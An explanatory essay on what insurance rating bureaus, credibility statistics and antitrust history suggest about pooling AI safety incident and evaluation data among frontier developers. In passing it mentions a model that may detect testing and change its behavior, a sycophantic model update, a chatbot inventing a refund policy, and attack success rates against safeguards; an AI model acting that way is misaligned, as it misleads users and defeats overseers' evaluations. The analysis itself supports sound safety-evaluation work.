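# What insurance rating bureaus can teach AI developers about sharing safety data

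## What is a rating bureau, and why compare it with data sharing among AI developers?

A rating bureau is an organization, historically run by insurance companies, that collects its members' claims records and sets or recommends the prices they charge. American property and liability insurers used these bureaus to set prices for much of the twentieth century. The bureaus' successors, which states license as advisory organizations, still pool the data and draft standard policies. But in most lines of insurance, each company now sets its own prices and is free to ignore what the organization publishes.

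Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), face a similar choice about safety. Each sees mainly its own accidents and test results, much as an insurer sees its own claims, and these are often too few to judge a risk by. Pooling the data could fill the gap, but the members of the pool would be competitors, and they can use a meeting about data to agree on how they will compete. The main difference is that insurers pooled figures that go directly into a price, whereas AI safety data bear on when a company releases a product and in what form.

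### From rating bureau to advisory organization

A rating bureau gathers statistics on premiums and losses, computes rating information, drafts standard policy forms and files the results with regulators on insurers' behalf, according to the entry *rating bureau* in the glossary of IRMI, an insurance publisher. *Ultimate Effects of McCarran-Ferguson Federal Antitrust Exemption on Insurer Activity are Unclear* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the pricing work step by step. The bureau first sorts policyholders into classes of risk and standardizes policies, so that one insurer's claims are comparable with another's. It then checks its members' figures and adds them up. Its actuaries estimate the cost of accidents that have happened but haven't yet been reported. Finally, in a step called "trending", they project the losses forward to the period that new policies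 will cover, using past trends and their own judgment about such things as medical costs and the attitudes of courts.

The bureau uses the pooled records to calculate a loss cost, which is the expected cost of claims per unit insured, not including insurers' expenses and profit. If the expected claims are $3 for every $1,000 of a hardware store's sales, the loss cost is $3. An insurer that pays high commissions may need to charge $5, while one with lower expenses may need only $4.20. Those prices are final rates, which include expenses and profit. Old-style bureaus published a final rate for all their members.

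According to IRMI, most states once required insurers by law to belong to the designated bureau and use its rates and forms. In *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson*, Thompson (2006) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that early and mid-century insurance cartels ran "stamping offices" to hold members to the cartel's rates and policy wording. Thompson was a senior vice president of one of the successor organizations and had reason to stress how it differed from its forerunners, but IRMI also describes compulsion.

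That successor, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), dates from 1971 and serves most lines of insurance other than workers' compensation. By Thompson's account, ISO never required insurers to follow its figures. It stopped developing final rates in 1989, ended insurers' control in 1994 and became a for-profit company in 1997. It now belongs to the data company Verisk Analytics, according to Insurer Brain's *Insurance Services Office*. The other large body, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), handles workers' compensation and has changed less. When GAO examined it in 2005, it was a nonprofit that provided some services in 38 states, and about two thirds of its 14 board members represented insurers.

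IRMI's *manual rates* says that "nearly all jurisdictions" have switched from final rates to advisory loss costs, which leaves a few under the old system. In Arizona, for instance, an insurer that belongs to a workers' compensation rating organization must still adopt that organization's rating system unless it files a "deviation". The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Rating Organization* describes this as either a uniform percentage increase or decrease or a change to the rate for some class of risk. Even a purely advisory loss cost has some influence on prices, because it makes up a significant part of the final rate, and legal experts told GAO that it sends insurers a strong pricing signal.

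### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court long ago read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would cover almost any business deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which restrains trade between them but may be reasonable.

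Breaking Section 1 also requires an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that a developer that decides on its own to pause a model has probably not broken Section 1, whatever the effect on the market. Two developers that promise each other to pause have made an agreement, so they could be breaking it.

Courts judge agreements between competitors under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, so a defendant cannot argue that the prices were fair or the motive good. The FTC puts price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing markets in this category, and Felstead adds agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harms and benefits to competition. According to the FTC, this includes considering whether the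 agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits.

It is doubtful whether safety itself counts as one of those benefits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of answers from antitrust experts, one expert said that a Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably stops courts from offsetting a loss of competition with some other kind of gain. On that reading, developers defending a joint safety project would do better to show that it gives customers a better product than that it makes the world safer.

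Exchanging information can break Section 1 even without an agreement on prices, because it can discourage price cuts. A seller cuts its price to win customers from rivals. If the rivals can immediately learn of the cut and match it, the cut wins no customers and costs the seller money on every sale, so the seller has little reason to make it. Sellers who keep one another informed can therefore end up with steady prices without promising each other anything.

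That is roughly what happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, who accounted for about 90% of shipments in the Southeast, would tell a competitor on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and they expected the same in return. They had no price schedule, prices were falling, and the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51. The Court still found a violation, because the exchange kept prices within a narrow range in a market with few dominant sellers, interchangeable products and buyers who would not buy more if prices fell. It distinguished an earlier case in which a trade association circulated average costs without naming the parties to any sale.

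Three justices dissented because they thought the government had not proved any harm to competition. Justice Fortas, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that he did not read the decision as making such exchanges illegal per se. So whether an exchange is legal depends on how old the data are, how finely the report breaks them down, and who gets to see them.

Putting an independent company in the middle does not remove the problem. Agri Stats, a data firm in Indiana, took figures on costs, output and prices directly from the accounts of competing meat processors, audited them, put them in common categories and sold the results back to the processors. A rating bureau works in much the same way. The complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) alleges that the reports were current and only loosely anonymous, and that Agri Stats supplied them to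 processors but refused them to meat buyers. One pork executive summed up the firm's consulting advice as "Just raise your price." The complaint also alleges that processors used the reports to spot chances to raise prices and to check that no competitor was about to expand.

In May 2026 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would require Agri Stats to drop non-public prices and company-level data, use data at least 45 days old on average, offer most of its information to buyers as well, and accept an outside monitor. The terms show which features of a data pool the government objects to, though a settlement is not a court's finding that the allegations were true.

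### Exemption, safe harbor and guidance

Competitors who want legal cover for cooperation can ask for three quite different things.

An exemption removes conduct from antitrust law entirely. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance where a state regulates it, except for boycott, coercion and intimidation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies' warnings to each other about cyber threats. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown of development.

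A safe harbor leaves the law in force but sets out conditions under which nobody will challenge or punish certain conduct. When California's Proposition 103 repealed insurers' exemption from the state's antitrust law, it kept safe harbors for certain activities, and GAO gives the collection of historical data as the typical example. The federal agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors had similar "safety zones", including one for groups with a combined market share of no more than 20%. In a safety-data pool, competing AI developers give safety data to a common body that returns it in some form. Felstead doubts that the 20% threshold would help frontier developers, which is surely right, since the point of such a pool is to include most of the leading companies.

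Guidance is weaker still, because it only states how the enforcement agencies read the law and what they intend to pursue. Private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses, and a new administration can change the agencies' position. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and in 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

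A company can also seek guidance on a specific plan by describing it to the Justice Department and asking for a "business review", a letter on whether the department would be likely to object. The Insurance Services Office's *Request for Business Review* (1992) sought such a letter for a product that would compare insurance premiums. ISO asked for the review even though it had about 1,400 participating insurers, licenses or registrations in all fifty states, and a federal exemption for much of its work.

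Whether insurers need their antitrust exemption to pool data is not fully settled. State insurance regulators, in NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, maintain that sharing loss data among competitors would violate antitrust law if states didn't regulate the bodies that do it. Most of the experts GAO consulted expected the sharing of historical data to survive in court without the exemption. They worried about joint trending, in which competitors, or a body acting for them, jointly estimate a large part of next year's price. The experts' view is probably the better guide, because they distinguished between kinds of data, while the regulators were describing the importance of their own role. There is little case law to support either view, since a court that finds the exemption applies generally doesn't decide whether the conduct would be illegal without it.

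### Incident data and evaluation data

AI safety data also come in kinds that differ in how close they are to a commercial decision.

Incident data are records of harms, near misses and security breaches involving AI systems. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes the case of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) uses this case to explain why a "near harm event" counts as an incident in the database, because the cars' behavior would have hurt someone if the surroundings had been different. A useful record describes such an event in detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a proposed template that covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context.

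People who collect these records do not yet agree on what to include. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an incident by harm that has occurred, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), while other definitions include near misses. The same paper separates safety incidents, in which an AI system harms someone outside it, from security incidents, in which an attacker harms the system. Reports of security incidents need more detail about the attacker. Before developers can pool their reports, they have to agree on definitions, much as rating bureaus standardized classes of risk, because reports that count different things can't be added together.

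Evaluation data are results from tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. One entry might be the share of dangerous requests a model refused. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models and published the findings. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, speculates that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

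Developers could understandably fear that sharing test results on unreleased models would expose their plans. A competitor can learn little about a company's plans from a report on last year's malfunction. But a test result on an unreleased model shows that the model exists and roughly how good it is, and a competitor may work out from that what is coming and when. Felstead counts projected release dates, like pricing plans, as commercially sensitive.

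The larger risk is that members who have all seen the same alarming result might agree on a response, such as not releasing any model of that kind before the spring. An agreement between developers to hold back the training or release of models is called a coordinated delay. It is the closest equivalent in AI to a bureau's final rate, because it turns shared information into a shared commercial decision. Even if the developers had excellent reasons for the delay, their customers would wait longer for the product, and none of the companies would have to worry about another releasing it first. Courts ordinarily treat an agreement to restrict output like price-fixing, under the per se rule, although they have sometimes declined to do so for arrangements they had little experience with. A pool that holds no price data could therefore still lead its members into the most serious kind of antitrust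 violation.

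## What does pooling data achieve, and would it achieve the same for AI?

An insurer that expects 100 claims a year will often see 90 or 110 with no change in the underlying risk. If it set prices by last year's total alone, it would charge too much after a bad year and too little after a good one. If ten such insurers pool their data, they expect 1,000 claims between them, and chance typically moves that total by only about 3%, compared with 10% for a single company. Each insurer then has a steadier estimate than it could make alone.

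AI developers could in principle benefit from pooling data as insurers do. But they have few serious incidents to pool, and several of the assumptions behind insurers' calculations don't hold for AI incidents. A safety-data pool would probably do more good by sharing warnings, test methods and findings about causes than by calculating average rates.

### How many claims make a reliable rate?

Actuaries call the weight that a set of data deserves its "credibility". Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of carpenters whose workers' compensation insurance costs $10 per $100 of payroll, while recent claims suggest a rate of $5. The new rate should probably lie somewhere between, and actuaries find it with this formula:

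estimate = Z × recent record + (1 − Z) × other information

Z is the credibility of the recent record, on a scale from 0 to 1. Atkinson's *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (2019) explains that Z is a purely statistical weight, and that a small record gets a low Z even if it is accurate.

To find Z, an actuary first works out how many claims would justify a weight of 1, or "full credibility". If claims happen independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of its average. With n expected claims, the typical error is therefore 1/√n of the total. The actuary chooses an acceptable error, k, and how confident to be of staying within it. A standard table turns that confidence into a number of standard deviations, z. Setting z/√n equal to k gives the number of claims required:

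n = (z/k)²

For 90% confidence of being within 5% of the true rate, z is 1.645 and n is (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. Mahler and Dean admit that 90% and 5% are somewhat arbitrary choices, but 1,082 is the usual standard. When a record has fewer claims, its weight is Z = √(claims/1,082).

| Record | Events | Weight (Z) | Likely error, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer | 100 | 0.30 | ±16% |
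| Ten insurers pooled | 1,000 | 0.96 | ±5% |
| One AI developer | 12 | 0.11 | ±47% |
| Five AI developers pooled | 60 | 0.24 | ±21% |

If the carpenters' record came from one insurer with 100 claims, the new rate would be $8.50, still close to the old one. If it came from ten such insurers, the rate would be $5.20. A small insurer can also use the pool's rate as the "other information" in its own estimate. The 70% of the weight that doesn't go to its own record then goes to a rate based on 1,000 claims. An insurer with several thousand claims of its own needs the pool much less.

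The benefits of pooling depend on the members insuring similar things. Atkinson warns that an industry average can make an estimate worse if it is drawn from insurers with different customers and different criteria for accepting them. The standard of 1,082 claims applies only to estimates of how often claims occur. To find the number needed to estimate their average size, an actuary multiplies 1,082 by the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of claim sizes to their mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, full credibility takes about 9,700 claims.

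### Applying the arithmetic to AI incidents

Suppose five frontier developers each record 12 serious incidents in a year. Each developer's own record would have a weight of 0.11, and pooling would raise it only to 0.24. At 60 incidents a year, the pool would take 18 years to reach full credibility. American tax rules for pension plans, which use the same square-root formula for death rates, give no weight to a plan's own record if it has fewer than 100 deaths.

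That makes the case look worse than it is, because actuaries chose 1,082 for setting prices. An error of 20% could ruin an insurer, but a safety team would often be glad to know a failure rate to within 20%. In Mahler and Dean's table, 30 events are enough for 90% confidence of being within 30%. By that standard, one developer's 12 incidents get a weight of 0.63, and the pool's 60 are more than enough for full weight. So small numbers alone don't rule out useful averages, but the assumptions behind the formula are a bigger obstacle.

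One assumption behind pooling data is that losses are independent. A house fire in Ohio doesn't make a house fire in Oregon more likely, but a flaw in an AI model can affect every company that uses it. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers' models account for more than 80% of business deployments.

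When events come in clusters, Mahler and Dean multiply the standard for full credibility by the ratio of the count's variance to its mean. If each underlying flaw causes ten incidents, that ratio is ten, and full credibility requires 10,820 incidents. The pool's 60 incidents then have a weight of 0.07, lower than the weight a single developer would get from 12 independent incidents.

Adding members doesn't solve this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk of a shared failure stays in an insurer's portfolio however large it grows. Suppose customers lose $1,000 each on average in an ordinary year, but there is a 2% chance of a bad model update that costs them $100,000 each. The expected loss is about $3,000 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $14,000, however many customers the insurer has.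 Developers have some protection, since many applications keep a backup model from another provider and companies often patch flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues say that attacks capable of disrupting all AI agents at once have so far occurred only as demonstrations.

The formula also assumes a steady rate. A car insurer can combine several years of claims because cars and drivers change little from year to year, and its actuaries can adjust for gradual trends. AI developers replace their models within months. A new model may lack the flaws that caused last year's incidents, and it may have new abilities that cause kinds of harm not found in the old data.

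AI also has no agreed measure of exposure. Insurers divide claims by a measure such as house-years, where one house-year is one house insured for one year. If four houses in 100 produce a claim each year, 1,082 claims correspond to about 27,000 house-years. AI developers could count users, messages or the amount of text processed, but a message count would treat a request for a poem the same as an instruction to delete a database.

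Without such a measure, a rising number of incidents means little. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, cites the Stanford AI Index's count of 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. Trout and colleagues present an index by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, in which incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Usage grew by about 350% a year over the same period, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The incident counts alone would make AI look more dangerous to use, when it may have become safer. The company considers the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

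Even with a common definition, incident counts would be unreliable because some failures go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, often doesn't crash. It may keep producing plausible but wrong answers. A developer with good monitoring will find more of these failures than a careless one, so it could look worse in the pooled data.

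Average costs would be harder still to estimate. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from C$812, which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list also includes a $25 million deepfake fraud. A chatbot's mistake, a crime and a dispute over training data have little in common, so their average would not help anyone prevent or insure against the next loss.

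### Pooling tests that find no failures

Tests avoid the exposure problem, because a developer knows exactly how many it ran. They often produce no failures, but that doesn't prove the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. A developer that runs 1,000 tests without a failure can therefore put its failure rate below 0.3%. Five developers that pool a total of 5,000 such tests can put it below 0.06%, apparently a fivefold gain without any extra testing.

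The gain is real only if the five systems are alike. Suppose one developer's model fails 0.25% of the time and the other four never fail. The faulty model has about an 8% chance of passing its 1,000 trials without a failure, so the pool has the same chance of a perfect record. If that happens, the pooled bound of 0.06% is about a quarter of the faulty model's true failure rate, whereas the developer's own bound of 0.3% would have been correct. The pooled bound is still correct for the average failure rate of the five models, which is 0.05%, but each customer uses a particular model, and some use the faulty one.

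The tests also have to be alike. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make an AI system misbehave that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are invalid because testers measure different things or measure them badly. It likens them to a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a mistake no competent medical researcher would make.

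Some testers, for example, count single attempts, while others make many attempts and count the best. An attack that works 2% of the time on one attempt will work at least once in 100 independent attempts about 87% of the time. Two developers with identical models could therefore report 2% and 87%. Results also depend on the choice of harmful requests, the model's settings, and the person or program that judges whether a response counts as harmful, since a lenient judge will count fewer harmful responses. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss comparing rates, but pooling them requires just as much consistency.

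Even with identical systems and tests, pooling would add little evidence about the rarest harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces harm in 0.1% of cases or in 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, reduces the odds of the higher rate by 23%. By the same formula, five developers with a combined 2,600 clean prompts would reduce those odds by 73%. But if the question is whether the rate is one in 100,000 or half that, the 2,600 prompts reduce the odds of the higher rate by only about 1%.

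Kaur's calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent. That assumption may fail if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior. Thousands of trials could then show little more than how the model behaves when tested, and pooling more of them wouldn't help.

### Do past AI losses predict future ones?

Insurers need an answer to this question because some of them are trying to sell cover for AI. Trout and colleagues start by defining expected loss as the cost of an incident, times its probability per unit of use, times the amount of use. Insurers currently know little about any of these. CSIS quotes a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey whose answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead of pricing it, and state regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of requests for such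 exclusions.

Trout and colleagues argue that past losses alone will be a poor guide. They cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help is doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. New uses and weaknesses appear at a similar pace, so loss data go out of date in months. They are more hopeful about estimating what an incident will cost. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text exposes its owner to much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and insurers have long records of such claims. They would rely more on tests of the current version to estimate how often a system will fail.

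CSIS has more confidence in loss records. It recommends a federal incident database before anything else, because the database would supply the frequency and cost figures that insurers need for pricing. Trout and colleagues also want a shared database but expect less from it. Their doubts about frequency seem justified given how fast the models change, though Trout's employer insures AI and has a commercial interest in how the market develops.

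Xu and colleagues note that no closed claim histories exist yet for AI agents, so they simulated a set of customers. Charging everyone who used the same product the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task. Basing the price on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about losses, but they illustrate Atkinson's warning about averaging unlike risks.

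Insurers have sometimes priced a new risk well with very little loss data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was roughly right. A government report from the same period had put it at once in 20,000. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants. AI insurers could likewise test the systems they cover, but they would have to do so far more often. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

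### What cyber insurance lost by keeping data apart

Cyber insurance is the closest example of a market that developed without much shared data. Trout and colleagues say that insurers kept their incident records to themselves, struggled to agree on minimum security measures and used inconsistent policy wording. They blame these failures for narrow cover, low limits, disputed claims and unstable prices. Businesses with cyber insurance are covered for only 28% of their losses in the average breach. Estimates of the insured share of cyber losses across the economy range from 1% to 10%.

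It is hard to say how much of this came from the shortage of data. Cyber attacks can also hit many companies at once, and the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021 would have strained even a well-informed market. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature, and emphasizes that insurers never developed a good way to check their customers' security. Better pooled records wouldn't have fixed that, because an insurer can know the average loss from ransomware without knowing whether a particular customer has working backups.

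American insurers' antitrust exemption mostly allowed them to pool data on cyber claims. Trout and colleagues identify competition as the main obstacle, because each company hoped its own data would give it an advantage in pricing a new kind of risk. Major insurers didn't set up a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics of insurers as private regulators point to other cases where insurers failed to coordinate, or underpriced risks to win market share. AI developers have similar reasons to keep useful data private, so an antitrust exemption might not be enough to make them share.

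### What a safety-data pool could do better

A pool could still calculate useful averages for common failures, such as false answers to factual questions, where developers can run the same tests and see thousands of failures. For serious and rare failures, passing on individual findings would work better.

Although a shared flaw makes averages unreliable, it also makes a warning more valuable. If a trick for getting around one company's safeguards also works on its competitors' models, the first company to discover it can help the others fix the problem before someone exploits it. The others can test the trick on their own models without knowing how often it has worked or whether it meets a common definition of an incident.

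By Kaur's figures, one harmful response in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds that harm occurs in one case in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000. That is about 266 times as much evidence as a clean run of the same length provides. A reproduced failure also shows that a model can do something harmful, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

Better test methods can also be more useful than additional trials. Kaur gives a hypothetical method that draws out harmful behavior from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt with this method is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. The rates are invented, and a method that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would not help a tester distinguish them. But the example suggests that a developer with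 a good method could help its competitors more by sharing it than by sending them thousands of test results. However, developers may then train their models to pass that particular test, which would make a pass much weaker evidence of safety.

A pool could also show developers kinds of failure they haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests ways to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a new kind of failure. The researchers repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961 and compared their limits with the true figures. Among other quantities, they track the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, because many such types suggest that more remain undiscovered. Developers could apply the idea to pooled reports, but they would first need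 a common list of failure types, and they would need to remember that voluntary reports aren't a random sample.

In anesthesiology, insurers have used pooled claims to learn why patients were harmed. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which studies confidential claims to find safer practices. Insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to anesthesiologists who adopted these practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many observers regard the project as a major reason. A comparison over two decades can't separate the project's effect from that of other medical advances. Still, the project could be useful without a precise accident rate, because a reviewer can often learn from a claim file why a patient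 died without knowing how many other operations went well.

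## How did insurers win the right to pool data?

American insurers won the right to pool data as part of a larger right to set prices together. Fire insurers had been agreeing on prices since the early nineteenth century, and states sometimes banned these agreements and sometimes encouraged them. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. Nine months later Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempted insurers wherever a state regulated them.

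Insurers accepted state regulation in exchange for an exemption from federal antitrust law. Congress didn't specify how good that regulation had to be, and the courts mostly declined to examine its quality. How much customers benefited therefore depended on their state's regulator.

### Price agreements and state bans

According to *Insurance Regulation* (Webel and Cobb, 2005), a report for Congress, fire insurers made money in years with few large fires, but a large fire could bankrupt many local companies at once. Insurers blamed "destructive competition" and formed cartels to keep prices high enough to build up reserves. *The McCarran-Ferguson Act* (Hunter, 2007) dates the first local associations to 1819 and a national one to 1866. Hunter, a consumer advocate who was asking the Senate to repeal the exemption, describes them simply as attempts to control prices. The two accounts are compatible,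 since a price that covers a rare disaster looks excessive in an ordinary year.

States responded to the bankruptcies by creating agencies to check insurers' reserves. They also taxed out-of-state insurers heavily. To escape state control, insurers asked Congress for a national insurance bureau, and when that failed they brought a test case, *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), arguing that Virginia was interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was a local contract and not an article of commerce, so Virginia could regulate it.

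The insurers had lost, but the ruling later protected them. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and the Sherman Act of 1890 rests on that power. If insurance wasn't commerce, the Act didn't apply to it. For 75 years after the ruling, only the states could stop insurers from fixing prices. By 1912, more than 20 states had "anti-compact" laws, which banned companies from combining to set rates.

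### The Merritt Committee accepts rating bureaus

New York considered a ban of its own in 1910, when a legislative committee led by Edwin Merritt investigated fire insurance. The committee supported the bureaus, arguing in the New York State Legislature's *Report of the Joint Committee of the Senate and Assembly* (1911) that even the largest company had too few fires to set a reliable rate for every type of building.

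It also argued that open competition drove prices below cost. A grocer knows what sugar costs and won't sell it for less, but an insurer sells a promise to pay for a fire that may never happen, so it can always cut the price and hope there is no fire. Of the 213 companies admitted to do business in New York in 1875, only 69 remained. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because great fires, as well as price wars, ruined insurers.

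The committee thought anti-compact laws had failed. In states with these laws, an independent "rater" worked out "advisory" rates and sold them to insurers. Insurers were free to ignore the rates, but the leading companies generally followed them. Prices didn't fall, and influential customers could bargain for discounts that ordinary customers couldn't get. Insurers could therefore keep prices fairly uniform without an agreement by all buying the same rates.

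The committee may have been too easily satisfied with the bureaus. It sent more than 600 letters inviting complaints and received about a dozen in reply. But few customers could have known whether they were paying too much, and the committee admitted that it couldn't tell either, because it lacked exact figures.

The figures were missing because the bureaus had no pooled loss data. According to *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), an opinion by the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, insurers began to pool their losses in the late nineteenth century. But the committee, which had questioned the companies at the time, found that the rating organizations held no classified loss records. Each insurer treated its own records as a trade secret, and the men who set the rates compared impressions. About twenty companies in Chicago had combined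 their records, but used them to pick out profitable customers.

The committee had little sympathy for this secrecy. It reasoned that an insurer's secret could only be that some customers paid too much for their risk and others too little. The same information could be used to correct the rates. Life insurers were already combining records on hundreds of thousands of lives, using punched cards and sorting machines. Fire insurers had been free to cooperate on prices in New York for years but still hadn't shared their data.

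The committee recommended that insurers be allowed to set rates together and agree to keep to them, under state supervision. Bureaus would file their rates with the state, keep records of their proceedings and hear complaints from property owners. The state would not set prices. The committee also didn't require insurers to report their losses, because each state might demand a different classification. Instead, it asked New York's insurance superintendent to work out a common plan with other states and the companies.

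The committee's one firm condition was that insurers must not force outsiders to uphold their agreement. New York's fire insurance exchange licensed thousands of brokers, who worked for customers, and could put a broker out of business for breaking its rules. The committee wanted the state to take over that power. Webel and Cobb report that most states followed New York in encouraging rating bureaus.

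### The South-Eastern Underwriters case

Missouri, one of the exceptions, tried to limit increases in fire insurance rates in 1922, and insurers bribed the political machine run by Tom Pendergast to keep the increases. According to Webel and Cobb, the state's attorney general discovered the bribery in 1939 and joined the U.S. attorney general in seeking criminal charges against the largest rating bureau, the South-Eastern Underwriters Association. The bureau covered Alabama, Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia.

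In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the government accused the association, its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals of two conspiracies, one to fix prices and the other to monopolize the market. Among stock companies, which are owned by shareholders, the members sold 90% of the fire insurance and related cover in the six states. They allegedly fixed both customers' premiums and agents' commissions.

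They also allegedly punished anyone who stayed outside. Members cut off non-member companies from reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy against very large losses. An agent who represented a non-member lost the right to represent any member. Customers who bought from non-members faced boycotts. The rating and inspection bureaus, which worked out the rates, also policed the scheme in five of the six states, along with local boards of agents.

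The insurers argued that insurance wasn't commerce, relying on *Paul v. Virginia*, and didn't argue that such conduct was legal. The trial court agreed that insurance wasn't commerce and dismissed the charges. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the law applied before anyone had proved the allegations. Thirty-five states filed briefs supporting the insurers.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found that insurance was interstate commerce. Only 18 of the companies had their head offices in the six states, while 127 had theirs in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. Between 1931 and 1941, fire insurers collected $488 million in premiums in the region and sent most of it to other states. *Paul* and the cases that followed it had all concerned state laws. Congress had passed no insurance law, so striking down those state laws would have left insurers almost unregulated.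 Black held that a rule designed to save state laws was a poor guide to what Congress could do.

The Court also held that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to cover insurance. The vote was four to three, according to Gordon's *South-Eastern Underwriters Association v. United States*. Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in part, conceded that insurance was in fact interstate commerce.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act's three conditions

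The decision alarmed the states as much as the insurers. States were collecting about $120 million a year in taxes on insurance premiums, by one congressman's figure, and it was no longer clear that they could. Insurers didn't know whether they could keep using rating bureaus. The fire companies had already asked Congress for a complete exemption from the Sherman Act. A bill to grant it passed the House but died in the Senate under threat of a veto.

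The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, then drafted a more limited bill. Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson introduced it, and President Roosevelt signed it on March 9, 1945. The Act confirmed that states could tax and regulate insurance. It also exempted conduct from federal antitrust law if the conduct met three conditions:

- It is part of the "business of insurance".
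- State law regulates it.
- It is not a boycott, coercion or intimidation, or an agreement to engage in them.

Under this test, a state could legalize some of what the South-Eastern Underwriters had allegedly done. Members of a bureau could set prices together if the state licensed the bureau and regulated its rates. But no state could authorize them to cut off a competitor's reinsurance or threaten its customers, because the third condition applies regardless of state law. Congress had made much the same distinction as the Merritt Committee, which accepted agreements among insurers but not pressure on outsiders.

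### A short moratorium or a lasting exemption?

Both houses of Congress had passed bills that suspended the antitrust laws for a limited time so that states and insurers could adjust. A conference committee, which reconciles the two houses' versions of a bill, kept a suspension of about three years and added that after 1948 the antitrust laws would apply "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law." A state could therefore extend the exemption indefinitely by regulating insurance.

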